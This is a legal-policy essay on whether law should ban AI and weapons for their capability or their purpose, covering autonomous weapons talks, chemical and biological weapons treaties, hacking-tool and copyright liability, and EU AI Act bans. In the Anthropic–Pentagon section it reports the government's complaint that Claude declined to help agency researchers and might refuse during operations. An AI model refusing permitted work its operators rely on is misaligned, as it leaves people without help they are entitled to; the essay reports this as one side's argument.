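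The ICRC starts from the shared premise but reaches a different conclusion. In its view, a human always makes the decision to attack when activating the system, and must be satisfied at that moment that every strike it might carry out will be lawful. The ship's captain can meet this standard, but the person launching the drone cannot, because no one can foresee everything that thousands of strangers will do in the next hour.

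The military lawyers Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher hold that legality depends on how a system is designed and where it operates, so autonomy alone doesn't make a weapon unlawful. They would accept the ship's gun in open water but would want to know more before accepting it in a crowded harbour. The drone over the city would be unlawful if it couldn't tell fighters from civilians, or recognise surrender, well enough for that setting. A much better drone might be lawful. This seems the most accurate account of existing law, but it lets the government that wants the drone have its own weapons reviewers judge the decisive facts.

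The United States prefers non-binding guidelines and argues that existing law is enough. Its position gives the same legal answers as Schmitt and Thurnher's for both examples, because guidelines don't change what is lawful. Guidelines have the advantage of being easy to revise, whereas a treaty based on the sensors of 2026 could ban a later weapon that kills fewer civilians than frightened soldiers do. But with only guidelines in place, if a government deployed the drone and announced that its target recognition was excellent, other states could cite only the general rules, and they would need evidence about the software that they are unlikely to get.

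The ICRC's ban covers the drone without requiring that evidence, because the drone targets people. It would also ban a hypothetical drone that recognises surrender better than any soldier. That drawback seems acceptable while no such drone exists, but less so if one ever does. The line between targeting people and targeting vehicles is also harder to enforce than the line between a rifle and a landmine. A software update could make a drone that targets vehicles target people instead, and a drone that attacks only tanks still kills their crews.

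### Whether unpredictability belongs to the weapon

Whether a weapon is unpredictable often depends on where it is used, although the ban on unpredictable weapons presupposes that a reviewer can find unpredictability in the weapon itself. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system wrongly attacks one in every 10,000 harmless things that pass its sensors. On a warship far from shore, where perhaps five harmless objects come near during a watch, it would make this mistake about once in 2,000 watches. Over a city where it scans 50,000 people in a day, the same system would attack about five of them every day. Its true error rate would probably also be higher in the city, where the software has to tell a rifle from an umbrella.

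Understanding a mechanism is also different from predicting its effects. A landmine's mechanism is easy to understand, but the soldier who lays it cannot know who will step on it. An image-recognition program may be impossible to explain in detail but still be predictable enough inside a fenced area that contains only enemy tanks. The ICRC's demand that users be able to explain a system's effects is therefore too strict if it means explaining the program's inner workings, but reasonable if it means knowing what the system will and won't attack where they intend to use it.

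The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable by design, and to ban the use of any autonomous weapon whose effects the user cannot predict in the particular circumstances. To avoid the first ban, it says, a weapon must be capable of lawful use in all the normal or expected circumstances of its use. This test is stricter than an Article 36 review, which can approve a weapon with conditions. Read literally, it would also rule out many ordinary weapons, such as a bomb with a very wide blast that an army expects to use both at sea and near towns.

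Unpredictability is more clearly a property of the weapon itself when the system keeps learning during an attack. The program has changed since it was tested, and moving it somewhere quieter doesn't make the tests valid again. A short range, a small battery or a physical barrier can still limit what such a system can reach. The ICRC's objection to swarms, that predictions about them would have to rest on probabilities, is weaker because predictions about artillery do too. The judges in the Martić case, for example, relied on how far an Orkan rocket was likely to stray. Probabilities are useless when nobody has good grounds for them, which is a serious possibility in war because the enemy is trying to deceive the sensors and conditions differ from those on any test range.

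For most systems, the draft's paragraph on effects "in the circumstances of their use" is right to treat unpredictability as depending on how and where a weapon is used. A ban on the weapon itself makes sense for the remaining systems, whose effects can't be kept within known limits in any setting where an army would realistically use them.

### The votes and talks of 2026

*AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that 163 countries voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons on 29 October 2026 in the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. The ICRC interprets the resolution as a call to negotiate an agreement. General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not oblige anyone to negotiate, so in practice the decision to do so lay with the CCW's members, who were due to hold a review conference in Geneva from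 16 November.

Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) wanted the conference to start treaty negotiations immediately. Løvold reports that they proposed 25 days of talks and a draft protocol in 2027. A Peruvian ambassador who was to chair one of the conference's committees proposed a slower schedule of 15 days of negotiation a year in 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol at the end.

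The conference ended on 21 November with a weaker outcome than either proposal. It gave the expert group two more years to "elaborate" an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) explains that the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any of them can block an agreement. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026), and Russia's procedural objections forced several formal meetings to be cancelled earlier in the week.

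Officials and campaigners disagreed about how bad the result was. In News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called it a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding treaty was still open. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate one. The ICRC's view is more convincing, because the UN Secretary-General had wanted a treaty concluded by the end of 2026 and the group had already spent three years on the text. A willing majority could negotiate outside the convention, as states did for anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, but the countries most active in building autonomous weapons would probably stay out.

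No treaty currently bans autonomous weapons as a class, and a government's promise to use AI only for lawful purposes does not rule out using it in such weapons.

### Anthropic and "all lawful purposes"

That gap was central to a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the court's opinion, describes how it began. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers, but its contracts still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and for "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term. Anthropic refused on 26 February. In early March Hegseth declared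 the use of Claude in the department's systems a significant supply chain risk, and the department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

The best argument for the contract's ban on autonomous warfare is that current models are not reliable enough to select and attack targets without people. This is a judgement about a capability in a particular setting, and it would hold even if every officer involved meant to obey the law. A sufficiently reliable model would remove the objection. The refusal to support mass surveillance needs a different defence, because greater reliability would only make the surveillance more effective.

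The Pentagon also had a serious argument, which was that a military that builds a model into its operations needs to know the model will do what it is told. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government pointed to an agency where Claude had declined to help researchers with their questions, and to Anthropic's objection that a possible operation would breach its terms. Officials feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. Both arguments are about reliability, since a model might attack the wrong target or stop working when soldiers depend on it.

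The phrase "all lawful purposes" excludes only what the law forbids. Schmitt and Thurnher argue that some autonomous weapons are lawful in some places, and the Pentagon's own lawyers would decide which. If the United States had joined a treaty with the ICRC's two bans, the phrase would have excluded autonomous attacks on people, and the two sides would have had much less to dispute. Without such a treaty, the supplier's contract was the only written rule that kept Claude out of these weapons altogether.

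The courts have split over the Pentagon's response, which relied on two statutes. In August a federal judge in California struck down the designation under one of them and found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking out. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) attributes the difference to the statutes' wording: the first concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a system, while the second covers the risk that "any person" will manipulate it. The majority in Washington concluded that the second statute requires no hostile intent. In Steptoe's summary, it was enough that Claude could be a risk, whatever its developer intended. The dissenting judge would have required malicious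 intent under both statutes.

The Washington ruling therefore judged an AI product apart from its maker's intent, though the feature that counted against Claude was its tendency to refuse. Neither case required the judges to decide whether an autonomous weapon is lawful or whether Claude would be safe in one. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later the request was still pending, and Morse thought the court would probably grant it, because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit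 Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The designation that the Washington court upheld remains in force, and the California injunction still blocks the other one.

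## Tests of purpose: chemical and biological weapons and dual-use tools

The treaties on chemical and biological weapons go further than the general law of weapons, because they forbid states even to make or keep such weapons. But they could not ban every substance that can kill, because some have peaceful uses. Waterworks disinfect drinking water with chlorine, which armies used as a poison gas in the First World War, and vaccine makers have to grow organisms that cause disease. Both treaties therefore make legality depend on purpose, a rule that lawyers call the general purpose criterion.

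### How purpose, type and quantity work together

Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention, in the text published by the OPCW, which oversees the treaty, defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes. This definition depends on what a chemical can do, so it covers chlorine and probably much of a pharmacy's stock. Article II(1)(a) then classes toxic chemicals, and the precursors that react to form them, as chemical weapons unless the holder intends them for a permitted purpose and "the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". The permitted purposes are peaceful ones such as industry, farming, research and medicine; protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons; military purposes that do not use poison as a method of warfare; and law enforcement, including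 riot control.

A good intention is therefore necessary but not sufficient. Suppose a terrorist group keeps a few grams of a toxic drug to poison commuters. The amount would look normal in a hospital, but the group's purpose makes the drug a chemical weapon. Suppose instead that a company holds 40 tonnes of a nerve-agent precursor and sincerely plans to make pesticide from it, but its factory could use only one tonne before the rest spoiled. Under the article's wording, the company's sincerity isn't enough, because the quantity doesn't fit the purpose.

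The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 sets a slightly different test. In Article I (reprinted by the National Academies Press), states promise never to develop, make, acquire or keep biological agents or toxins unless the types and quantities have a "justification" for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes. According to Goldblat (1997), in *The Biological Weapons Convention*, the negotiators meant "prophylactic" to cover diagnosis, therapy and immunisation, and "protective" to cover such things as masks, air filters and detectors. Neither word permits a state to keep agents for deterrence or retaliation, even if it promises never to use them first. The meaning of "other peaceful purposes" has remained unclear, though Goldblat assumes that it includes scientific experiments.

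The word "intended" in the chemical treaty refers to the holder's state of mind, whereas "justification" in the biological treaty refers to reasons that other people can assess. To justify a large anthrax culture, a government needs a vaccine programme, or something similar, that would plausibly use that much. This test is a little closer to judging the material apart from anyone's intent, although the same culture can still be lawful in one laboratory and unlawful in another.

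### Nerve agents in small amounts

Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention lists the chemicals that worried the negotiators most, including nerve agents. The treaty's verification rules, reproduced in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, allow a state to hold even these chemicals for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, in types and quantities that those purposes justify. Industry, farming and law enforcement are not permitted purposes for Schedule 1 chemicals. A state may never hold more than one tonne of these chemicals in total for the permitted purposes, or acquire more than one tonne in a year.

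Supervision increases with the amount:

- A laboratory that makes less than 100 grams a year for research, medicine or pharmaceuticals does not have to declare it under these rules or accept inspections.
- A facility that makes between 100 grams and 10 kilograms a year for the same purposes needs its government's approval, must file declarations and must admit inspectors. One other facility may make up to 10 kilograms a year for protective purposes, on similar terms.
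- Anything larger has to take place at a single small-scale facility, where no reaction vessel may hold more than 100 litres.

The one-tonne limit applies whatever the purpose. A government with 1.2 tonnes of nerve agent breaks the treaty even if it wants all of it for testing gas masks. A government with 900 kilograms is under the limit but still has to justify the amount. This limit is the closest thing in either treaty to a prohibition independent of intent, and it applies to the amount of the substance rather than to the substance itself.

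For smaller amounts, type and quantity are evidence of purpose. Inspectors can check how much nerve agent a facility has made, whether the amount fits the declared need, and whether any is missing, even though they cannot observe what a government intends. The strictest weapons treaties therefore still depend on purpose, but they do not rely on the holder's own account of it.

The chemical treaty's definition of a weapons factory contains another idea that could be useful for AI. The definition covers equipment designed, built or used since 1946 for the final stage of making a Schedule 1 chemical, or any other chemical that could be used in weapons and has "no use, above 1 tonne per year" in the country for permitted purposes. Plants with the capacity to make less than a tonne are exempt, whatever their actual output. The "no use" condition is close to a no-lawful-use test, except that very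 small lawful uses don't count. It therefore avoids the empty-desert problem in weapons law, where one imaginable lawful use can save a weapon from a ban. A legislature could write a similar rule for AI by disregarding any lawful use of a dangerous capability that only a handful of laboratories need, and letting those laboratories apply for permission.

### Where quantity stops being useful evidence

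Quantity is much weaker evidence of purpose for biological agents. Goldblat notes that states have never agreed how much of an agent each peaceful purpose requires, and that the biological treaty does not oblige them to declare what they hold. Accounting for material, which helps inspectors under some other arms agreements, is impractical here. A country that has developed an agent can produce large amounts of it quickly, so a small stock today doesn't show that the stock will be small next month. Goldblat concludes that hostile intentions "cannot be verified". The Soviet Union declared that it had no prohibited biological weapons, which turned out to be untrue.

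AI models resemble biological agents in that anyone who has a model's weights can copy them at almost no cost, and one copy is enough to do harm. The nearest equivalent to the quantity of an agent might be the number of people with access to a model, but that is poor evidence of purpose, since a criminal needs only one account and a hospital may need thousands.

Type is a more promising test. If a company says it is building an assistant to handle parcel complaints but has trained it on methods for making nerve agents, the stated purpose does not explain the training. A regulator could treat the mismatch as evidence, much as an inspector would treat an unexplained tonne of a precursor chemical. This works well only for narrow systems. A company building a general model can say its purpose is to help with everything, including chemistry, and almost any skill is consistent with that purpose.

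### Equipment "specifically designed" for weapons

The chemical treaty has separate rules for hardware. Article II(1)(b) covers munitions and devices "specifically designed" to cause death or other harm by releasing toxic chemicals, and Article II(1)(c) covers equipment "specifically designed" for use directly in connection with employing them. Neither rule has an exception for permitted purposes. An empty shell built to spray nerve agent is therefore a chemical weapon by itself, even if its present owner only wants it for a museum, because the test depends on the designer's intent rather than the owner's.

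Article I(2) of the biological treaty similarly bans weapons, equipment and means of delivery "designed to use" biological agents or toxins for hostile purposes or in armed conflict. When it signed, Switzerland complained that there were "scarcely any" items specific to this use, and on ratifying in 1976 it reserved the right to decide for itself which items the ban covered. The United States objected to the reservation but agreed that few such items existed. In its view, the ban covered only equipment whose design showed either that it could have no other use or that it was "specifically intended" to be capable of the banned use. The notes to the Washington list of the convention's parties record both positions.

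An AI model might fall under these rules, but this is uncertain because neither definition mentions software. The best candidate would be a specialised model, such as one trained to calculate how nerve agent from a particular shell spreads over a city and to choose where the shells should land. An artillery computer built for that job would plainly be equipment, and moving the calculation into a program that runs on any computer shouldn't change that. One could object that "equipment" ordinarily means physical objects, and that emergency planners use similar calculations to predict where a gas leak will drift. But planners don't need the shell's firing tables, so the model's design would reveal its purpose. The case for including this model seems stronger than the case against.

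A model that invents new nerve agents would be more alarming but fits the wording less well. Article II(1)(c) concerns the employment of munitions, which happens long after a chemical is invented. The definition of a weapons factory covers the final stage of production, which also comes after invention. If a government built a similar model for a germ-weapons programme, the better legal argument would be that the government was developing the agent itself, which Article I of the biological treaty forbids. Goldblat notes that the treaty also bans helping anyone else acquire such weapons.

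A general model that nobody built for weapons falls outside the "specifically designed" rules, even if it is more dangerous than a crude specialised one. Someone could argue that the American phrase "specifically intended to be capable" covers such a model, because AI developers test for dangerous skills before release, so a company may know that its model can help with a weapon and sell it anyway. How much current models help is a separate empirical question. But knowing about an ability is different from designing for it. If knowledge were enough, crop-spraying aircraft would count as biological weapons equipment, since it is well known that they could spray biological agents.

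Both treaties bind states, so they would apply to companies through national laws. The biological treaty requires each party to prohibit and prevent the banned activities on its territory, but when Goldblat wrote, not every party had done so.

### Hacking tools under the Budapest Convention

Article 6 of the Convention on Cybercrime, which opened for signature in Budapest in 2001, requires parties to criminalise producing, selling, importing, distributing or otherwise making available a device, including a computer program, "designed or adapted primarily" for the offences of breaking into computers, intercepting private data, or damaging data or systems. It also covers obtaining such a device for use, and possessing one. According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, the aim was to stop a black market in hacker tools at its source, before anyone attacks a computer.

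The drafters argued at length about the word "primarily". They rejected a proposal to cover only devices designed exclusively or specifically for crime, because prosecutors could face "insurmountable difficulties of proof". Presumably, a defendant would only have to name one innocent use. They also rejected a proposal to cover all devices, including those made and sold legally, because guilt would then depend entirely on the defendant's intent. They compromised by covering devices "objectively designed, or adapted, primarily for the purpose of committing an offence". According to the explanatory report, this wording alone should exclude most dual-use devices.

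A prosecutor who proves that a program meets this description must still prove that the defendant acted intentionally and without right, and directly intended that someone use it to commit one of the listed offences. The convention also excludes tools made for authorised testing or for protecting a computer system. A security firm may therefore write a program that cracks passwords and sell it to banks that want to test their own staff's passwords.

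Countries may require that a person possess several prohibited items before possession becomes a crime because, according to the explanatory report, the number of items bears directly on proving criminal intent. Quantity plays a similar role in the chemical treaty, but it is again weak evidence for software, since ten copies of a program are no more useful to an attacker than one. Parties can also opt out of much of Article 6, but they must at least criminalise selling, distributing or making available passwords and similar access data.

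The word "primarily" in Article 6 works well for ordinary programs. It stops a seller of burglary software from escaping liability because the software might have some educational value, without restricting useful tools. The word is less helpful for a general model that is extremely good at finding software flaws. If such a model has a thousand uses and one is criminal, crime is not its primary purpose, however much damage the criminal use does. Article 6 was meant for tools whose main purpose is also the dangerous one.

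### Video recorders, file sharing and internet access

American copyright law has its own rules for companies whose products help other people break the law. The first important case concerned Sony's Betamax, a home video recorder that owners could use to record a programme and watch it later, or to copy programmes and sell the copies. Film companies argued that Sony was responsible for its customers' copying. A lower court agreed, holding that infringement was the recorder's "major use" or at least its "most conspicuous" one. In 1984 the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision by five votes to four, because the recorder was "capable of substantial noninfringing uses", including recording a programme at home to watch later.

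This rule is very generous to manufacturers because it requires only that the product be capable of a substantial lawful use. A court need not decide whether lawful use is more common than unlawful use, or whether its benefits outweigh the harm. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains that the Court borrowed the idea from patent law, which protects sellers of ordinary goods that some buyers use to infringe a patent.

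The Grokster case of 2005 limited this protection. Grokster distributed software that let people share any kind of file directly with one another, but people mostly used it to copy music and video illegally. The Court decided that a jury could hold Grokster and another company liable because they had promoted their software as a tool for infringement, partly by marketing it to users of Napster, an earlier file-sharing service. A substantial lawful use therefore doesn't protect a company that encourages the unlawful one. Liability depends on the company's own conduct, which is easier to prove than what it privately hoped.

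The U.S. Supreme Court case *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026) arose when Sony and other music companies sued Cox, an internet provider with about six million subscribers. Over roughly two years, a firm working for the music companies sent Cox 163,148 notices that linked subscribers' accounts to illegal copying. The companies complained that Cox had cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement in that period, while cutting off hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Cox replied that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98 per cent of the infringement identified. A jury awarded the music companies a billion dollars.

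On 25 March 2026 the Court unanimously ruled for Cox. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven justices, held that a provider is liable for contributing to a user's infringement only if it intended its service to be used for infringement. A copyright owner can prove this intent by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or that the service is "tailored to" infringement, meaning it has no substantial lawful use. Knowing that some customers will infringe, and failing to stop them, is not enough. According to Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, the majority apparently rejected an older standard, under which courts held companies liable if they knew about an infringement and materially contributed to it.

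Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but objected to limiting liability to these two grounds. She thought the earlier cases had left open other grounds, such as aiding and abetting. She also warned that internet providers would now have little reason to act against customers who repeatedly infringe. The Congressional Research Service expects the ruling to make it harder to hold AI companies liable when their users infringe copyright.

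If courts applied Cox to AI more widely, it would undercut much of the argument for prohibiting a capability regardless of who deploys it. That argument relies on how users as a whole can be expected to behave, and under Cox that expectation is not enough to establish liability. But the decision concerns copyright, where Congress has written no general rule on responsibility for other people's infringement and the Court was reluctant to invent one. The harm was also mostly lost money, which a court can order the infringers to repay. A rule that lets companies ignore foreseeable harm is tolerable when the harm is copying, but it would not be if the harm were mass killing.

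### Three programs and several purposes

The tests differ partly because they concern different people's purposes. The general purpose criterion concerns the purpose of whoever holds the material, and the "specifically designed" rules concern the designer's purpose. The Budapest Convention requires both a criminal design and criminal intent in the defendant, who may be the designer, a seller or a later owner. Grokster concerns the distributor's conduct. Sony is the only one of these tests that depends solely on what the product can do, and it uses that capability to excuse a product rather than condemn it.

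Three hypothetical programs show the difference this makes. The first is a narrow attack tool that breaks into hospital networks and locks patients' records until someone pays. The second is a general model that writes letters and computer code and can also find software flaws. The third is a fine-tuned model that a criminal made by downloading the general model's weights and training it further on working exploits. The table applies the Budapest Convention directly and the other tests by analogy, with "unlawful" in place of "infringing" or "chemical weapon".

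| Test | Narrow attack tool | General model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| General purpose criterion | Unlawful unless the holder has a permitted purpose, such as a security drill | Depends on the holder | Unlawful in the criminal's hands |
| "Specifically designed" | Unlawful for any holder | Lawful | Unlawful if fine-tuning counts as design |
| Budapest Convention | Crime, if the person charged intends an attack | No crime | Crime, because the criminal "adapted" it for attacks |
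| Sony | No protection | Protects the supplier | Probably protects the supplier |
| Grokster | Liability for promoting attacks | No liability unless the supplier promotes attacks | Liability for promoting attacks |

Even the narrow tool is lawful under some tests. If a security firm wrote an identical program so that a hospital could rehearse an attack, the Budapest Convention would exempt it as a tool for authorised testing. If a computer historian acquired the criminal's version for an archive, he would commit no offence under the convention, because he doesn't intend an attack, but he would be holding a banned object under a "specifically designed" rule. The stricter rule is easier to enforce, since nobody has to investigate the historian's intent, but it punishes some harmless people.

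The fine-tuned model exposes a weakness in the Sony rule. A model fine-tuned for attack may still be able to write letters and correct spreadsheets, which are substantial lawful uses. The criminal could sell it as an all-purpose assistant and claim the same protection as the makers of the Betamax. A court could avoid this result by considering only what the fine-tuning added, or it could use Grokster if the criminal had advertised the model for attacks. The words "or adapted" in the Budapest Convention deal with the problem better. They make the person who did the fine-tuning responsible for the change, and not the original developer unless the developer also intended an attack. Proving the purpose of the fine-tuning would still be hard in some cases, because a defender might train a model on the same exploits to learn how to stop them. Advertisements, customers and features for hiding from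 the police would be better evidence than the training data.

The general-purpose model is the hardest case for all these tests. If a gang uses it to break into hospital computer systems, a test based on the holder's purpose would prohibit the gang from possessing the model, but tests based on the designer's purpose would not. If the model's ability to find software flaws is dangerous mainly because many unknown users will abuse it, no purpose test covers the developer, who may sincerely regret that the ability exists. The one-tonne limit on nerve agents suggests a different approach, because it applies even to holders who sincerely have a permitted purpose. The equivalent for a model would be a limit on its capability or on the number of people with access to it, regardless of the developer's intent.

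## AI systems banned for their purpose or their effect

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 explicitly covers AI systems, so it doesn't matter whether a model counts as "equipment" or a "device". Article 5 bans certain practices outright. Some of these bans depend on what a system does to people, and others on how it was built or where it is used. In July 2026 the EU added two more bans, on sexual images, which apply from 2 December 2026. The Act calls the developer the "provider".

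### "The objective, or the effect"

The first prohibition concerns manipulation. In the text reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Prohibited AI Practices*, Article 5(1)(a) applies when four conditions are met:

1. The system uses subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
2. It has "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
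3. They therefore take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
4. This causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

Suppose a betting company trains a chatbot to maximise deposits. The chatbot learns to message customers late at night, just after they lose, with invented stories about other people's wins. The managers wanted revenue and never discussed manipulation. The effect on customers is enough to meet the second condition, though the managers would have a good defence if only the objective counted. The Act's preamble confirms that neither the developer nor the deployer needs to have intended the harm.

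The first condition is more awkward because it still contains the word "purposefully". The managers could say that nobody chose the technique. A regulator could reply that the word describes the technique (a false story told to get a deposit) and not anyone's state of mind, since otherwise the words "or the effect" would matter only for subliminal techniques. The regulator's reading seems better, but a court might disagree. Article 5(1)(b) avoids the problem because it doesn't contain the word "purposefully". It bans systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, again with a harmful objective or effect. If the chatbot worked mostly on customers deep in debt, the regulator could rely on that prohibition instead.

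Neither prohibition covers the mere ability to manipulate. A general model that could write the same messages would not fall under Article 5(1)(a) unless it used such techniques on people and significant harm was at least likely.

The ban on social scoring in Article 5(1)(c) also depends on consequences. It covers systems that rate people over time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics, if the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated setting, or to treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate. A city that used such a score to deny families a nursery place because the parents had unpaid parking fines would probably breach it. The ban would not apply if the city kept the same score on file and it had no consequences for the families.

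### Method and setting

Other prohibitions in Article 5 depend on method. One bans systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or on personality traits, though police may still use a system to support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. Another bans AI systems that build or expand facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping of faces from the internet or from CCTV footage. This prohibition would not apply to a company that built an equally large database from volunteered photographs, even if its system recognised faces just as well.

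The ban on emotion recognition depends mainly on setting. It prohibits using AI to infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. An employer may not use such a system to check whether call-centre staff sound bored. The ban does not cover a shop that uses the same software to find out whether customers like a display, but the Act classifies the shop's system as high-risk.

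The Act allows high-risk systems if their developers manage risks, meet quality standards for training data, keep technical documentation, and provide for human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a law firm's summary of the July amendments, lists biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services among the fields covered. These requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as those covered by safety legislation. Using a camera and program to read a cashier's mood may therefore be illegal, while using the same equipment on a customer is only regulated.

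The high-risk category shows that European legislators did not regard emotion recognition as unacceptable in itself. They may have thought that an employee can't refuse her employer as easily as a customer can shop elsewhere. That is a judgement about power in a particular relationship, which testing the software in a laboratory would not reveal.

### Tools for making abuse images

Software for making sexual images of children comes closer than any other AI system to having no lawful use. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in the Official Journal of the European Union, amends Article 5 to ban it, along with software for making intimate images of people without their consent. Neither ban was in the European Commission's November 2025 proposal. According to Cuatrecasas, the member states' governments and the European Parliament added them during the negotiations.

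The new Article 5(1)(ba) bans placing on the market, putting into service or using an AI system that "generates or manipulates" realistic pictures, video, sound or similar material depicting an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexually explicit behaviour. The ban does not apply if that person's consent is "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit". Article 5(1)(bb) applies the same ban to systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material, as an earlier EU directive defines it, "except where a 'without right' defence applies under national law".

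Consent makes an image lawful, so the ban on non-consensual images does not depend on a tool having no lawful use. A developer may sell a tool intended for making nude pictures of real people, but the preamble expects the developer to have a reliable way of collecting and demonstrating their consent. An application like DeepNude could stay on sale only if its seller met this expectation. The requirement partly answers the objection that a model cannot determine whether the person in a picture agreed, because the company that distributes the tool can check.

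Consent is irrelevant to abuse images of children, but the "without right" exception still allows a few uses. Police may generate such material to investigate crime, and testers may try to make a system produce it to check that the system complies with the ban. As with the chemical treaty's definition of a weapons factory, these few legitimate needs do not make the product lawful for everyone else.

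The UK has instead used criminal law. *Crime and Policing Act 2026, Section 72* (2026) makes it an offence to "make or adapt a thing for use for creating, or facilitating the creation of" child sexual abuse images. Possessing, supplying or offering to supply such a thing is also an offence. A "thing" includes a program, information in electronic form and a service, which is wide enough to cover a model's weights or a website. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

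Someone charged with possessing the tool has a defence if they can prove that it arrived unrequested and that they did not keep it for an unreasonable time, or if they neither knew nor had cause to suspect what it was. Further defences protect criminal investigators, the intelligence agencies and Ofcom, the communications regulator. According to the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*, ministers can permit organisations to hold these tools for purposes such as testing. Otherwise, the holder's reasons do not matter. Someone who keeps such a model out of curiosity and never runs it commits the offence, because the offence depends on why somebody made or adapted the model.

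This offence was not yet in force at the last check, in late August. The Act received royal assent on 29 April 2026, and the law firm Kingsley Napley (2026) gave 29 June as the date it would take effect. But the government's online copy of the relevant part of the Act, *Sexual offences and offenders*, still marked section 72 as prospective.

For intimate images of adults, the UK has mostly targeted conduct. Offences of creating such images, or asking someone else to, came into force on 6 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Content moderation regulation in Data (Use and Access) Bill*. *Crime and Policing Act 2026, Section 99* (2026) also covers making or supplying "purported intimate image generators". The word "purported" suggests that a seller's claims about the tool may matter as much as what it can do.

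### General image models and missing safeguards

A general image model may be able to make the same pictures as a tool built for abuse. Suppose one company offers such a model on its website with filters that reliably block sexual images of children and of real people. A rival offers artists an equally capable model without filters. Neither company wants anyone to make illegal images.

The EU rule treats the two companies differently. Under the new Article 5(1a), a developer breaches the ban if making the prohibited material is the system's "intended purpose", which is true of neither model. A developer also breaches it if both of two conditions hold. First, the system's "design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functionalities" make the material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", without significant technical modification. Second, the system lacks "reasonable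 and adequate technical safety measures and other safeguards" to prevent that outcome reliably and to correct misuse that people observe or report. The rival therefore breaks the law if its customers can get abuse images by typing an ordinary request, even though its purpose is innocent. The company with the filters complies with the ban as long as they work well enough.

Missing safeguards are therefore decisive under the EU rule, while capability is only part of the evidence. Under the preamble, the ban should not stop developers from "developing the technical capabilities" to generate images and video. Legislators had considered simpler wording. In comments published in the Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Ireland supported a ban on systems that "enable" the generation of such material, but asked for careful drafting to avoid unintended consequences. This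 caution was sensible, since a good general image model enables many things. The European Parliament's earlier draft, described in Slaughter and May's *AI Omnibus update*, exempted developers and users who had put effective safety measures in place.

The EU rule could work almost like a ban on a capability if a model were so capable, and so easy to trick, that even the best known safeguards failed. According to the preamble, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce the chance of it. The developer of such a model would meet the first requirement but not the second, and could not lawfully put the model on the market, however good its intentions. The text supports this strict reading because it requires the measures to prevent the outcome reliably, though the developer would probably reply that the law requires only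 "reasonable" measures and that nobody could have done more. The general argument for prohibition follows the same logic.

Published weights make the rule harder to apply. Users could remove Stable Diffusion's early filter by deleting a few lines of code. That is hardly a "significant technical modification", so a filter that weak might not protect the developer. Retraining a model on a large collection of abuse images probably is significant, and responsibility would fall on whoever did it. A developer who plans to publish weights would be safer removing sexual material from the training data, which the preamble lists as a possible measure.

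A deployer breaks the EU rule only by using a system "for the purpose of" making the prohibited material. A magazine that illustrates its articles with the rival's unfiltered model does not break the rule, even if the model once produces an illegal picture by accident. The developer, however, cannot use good intentions as a defence.

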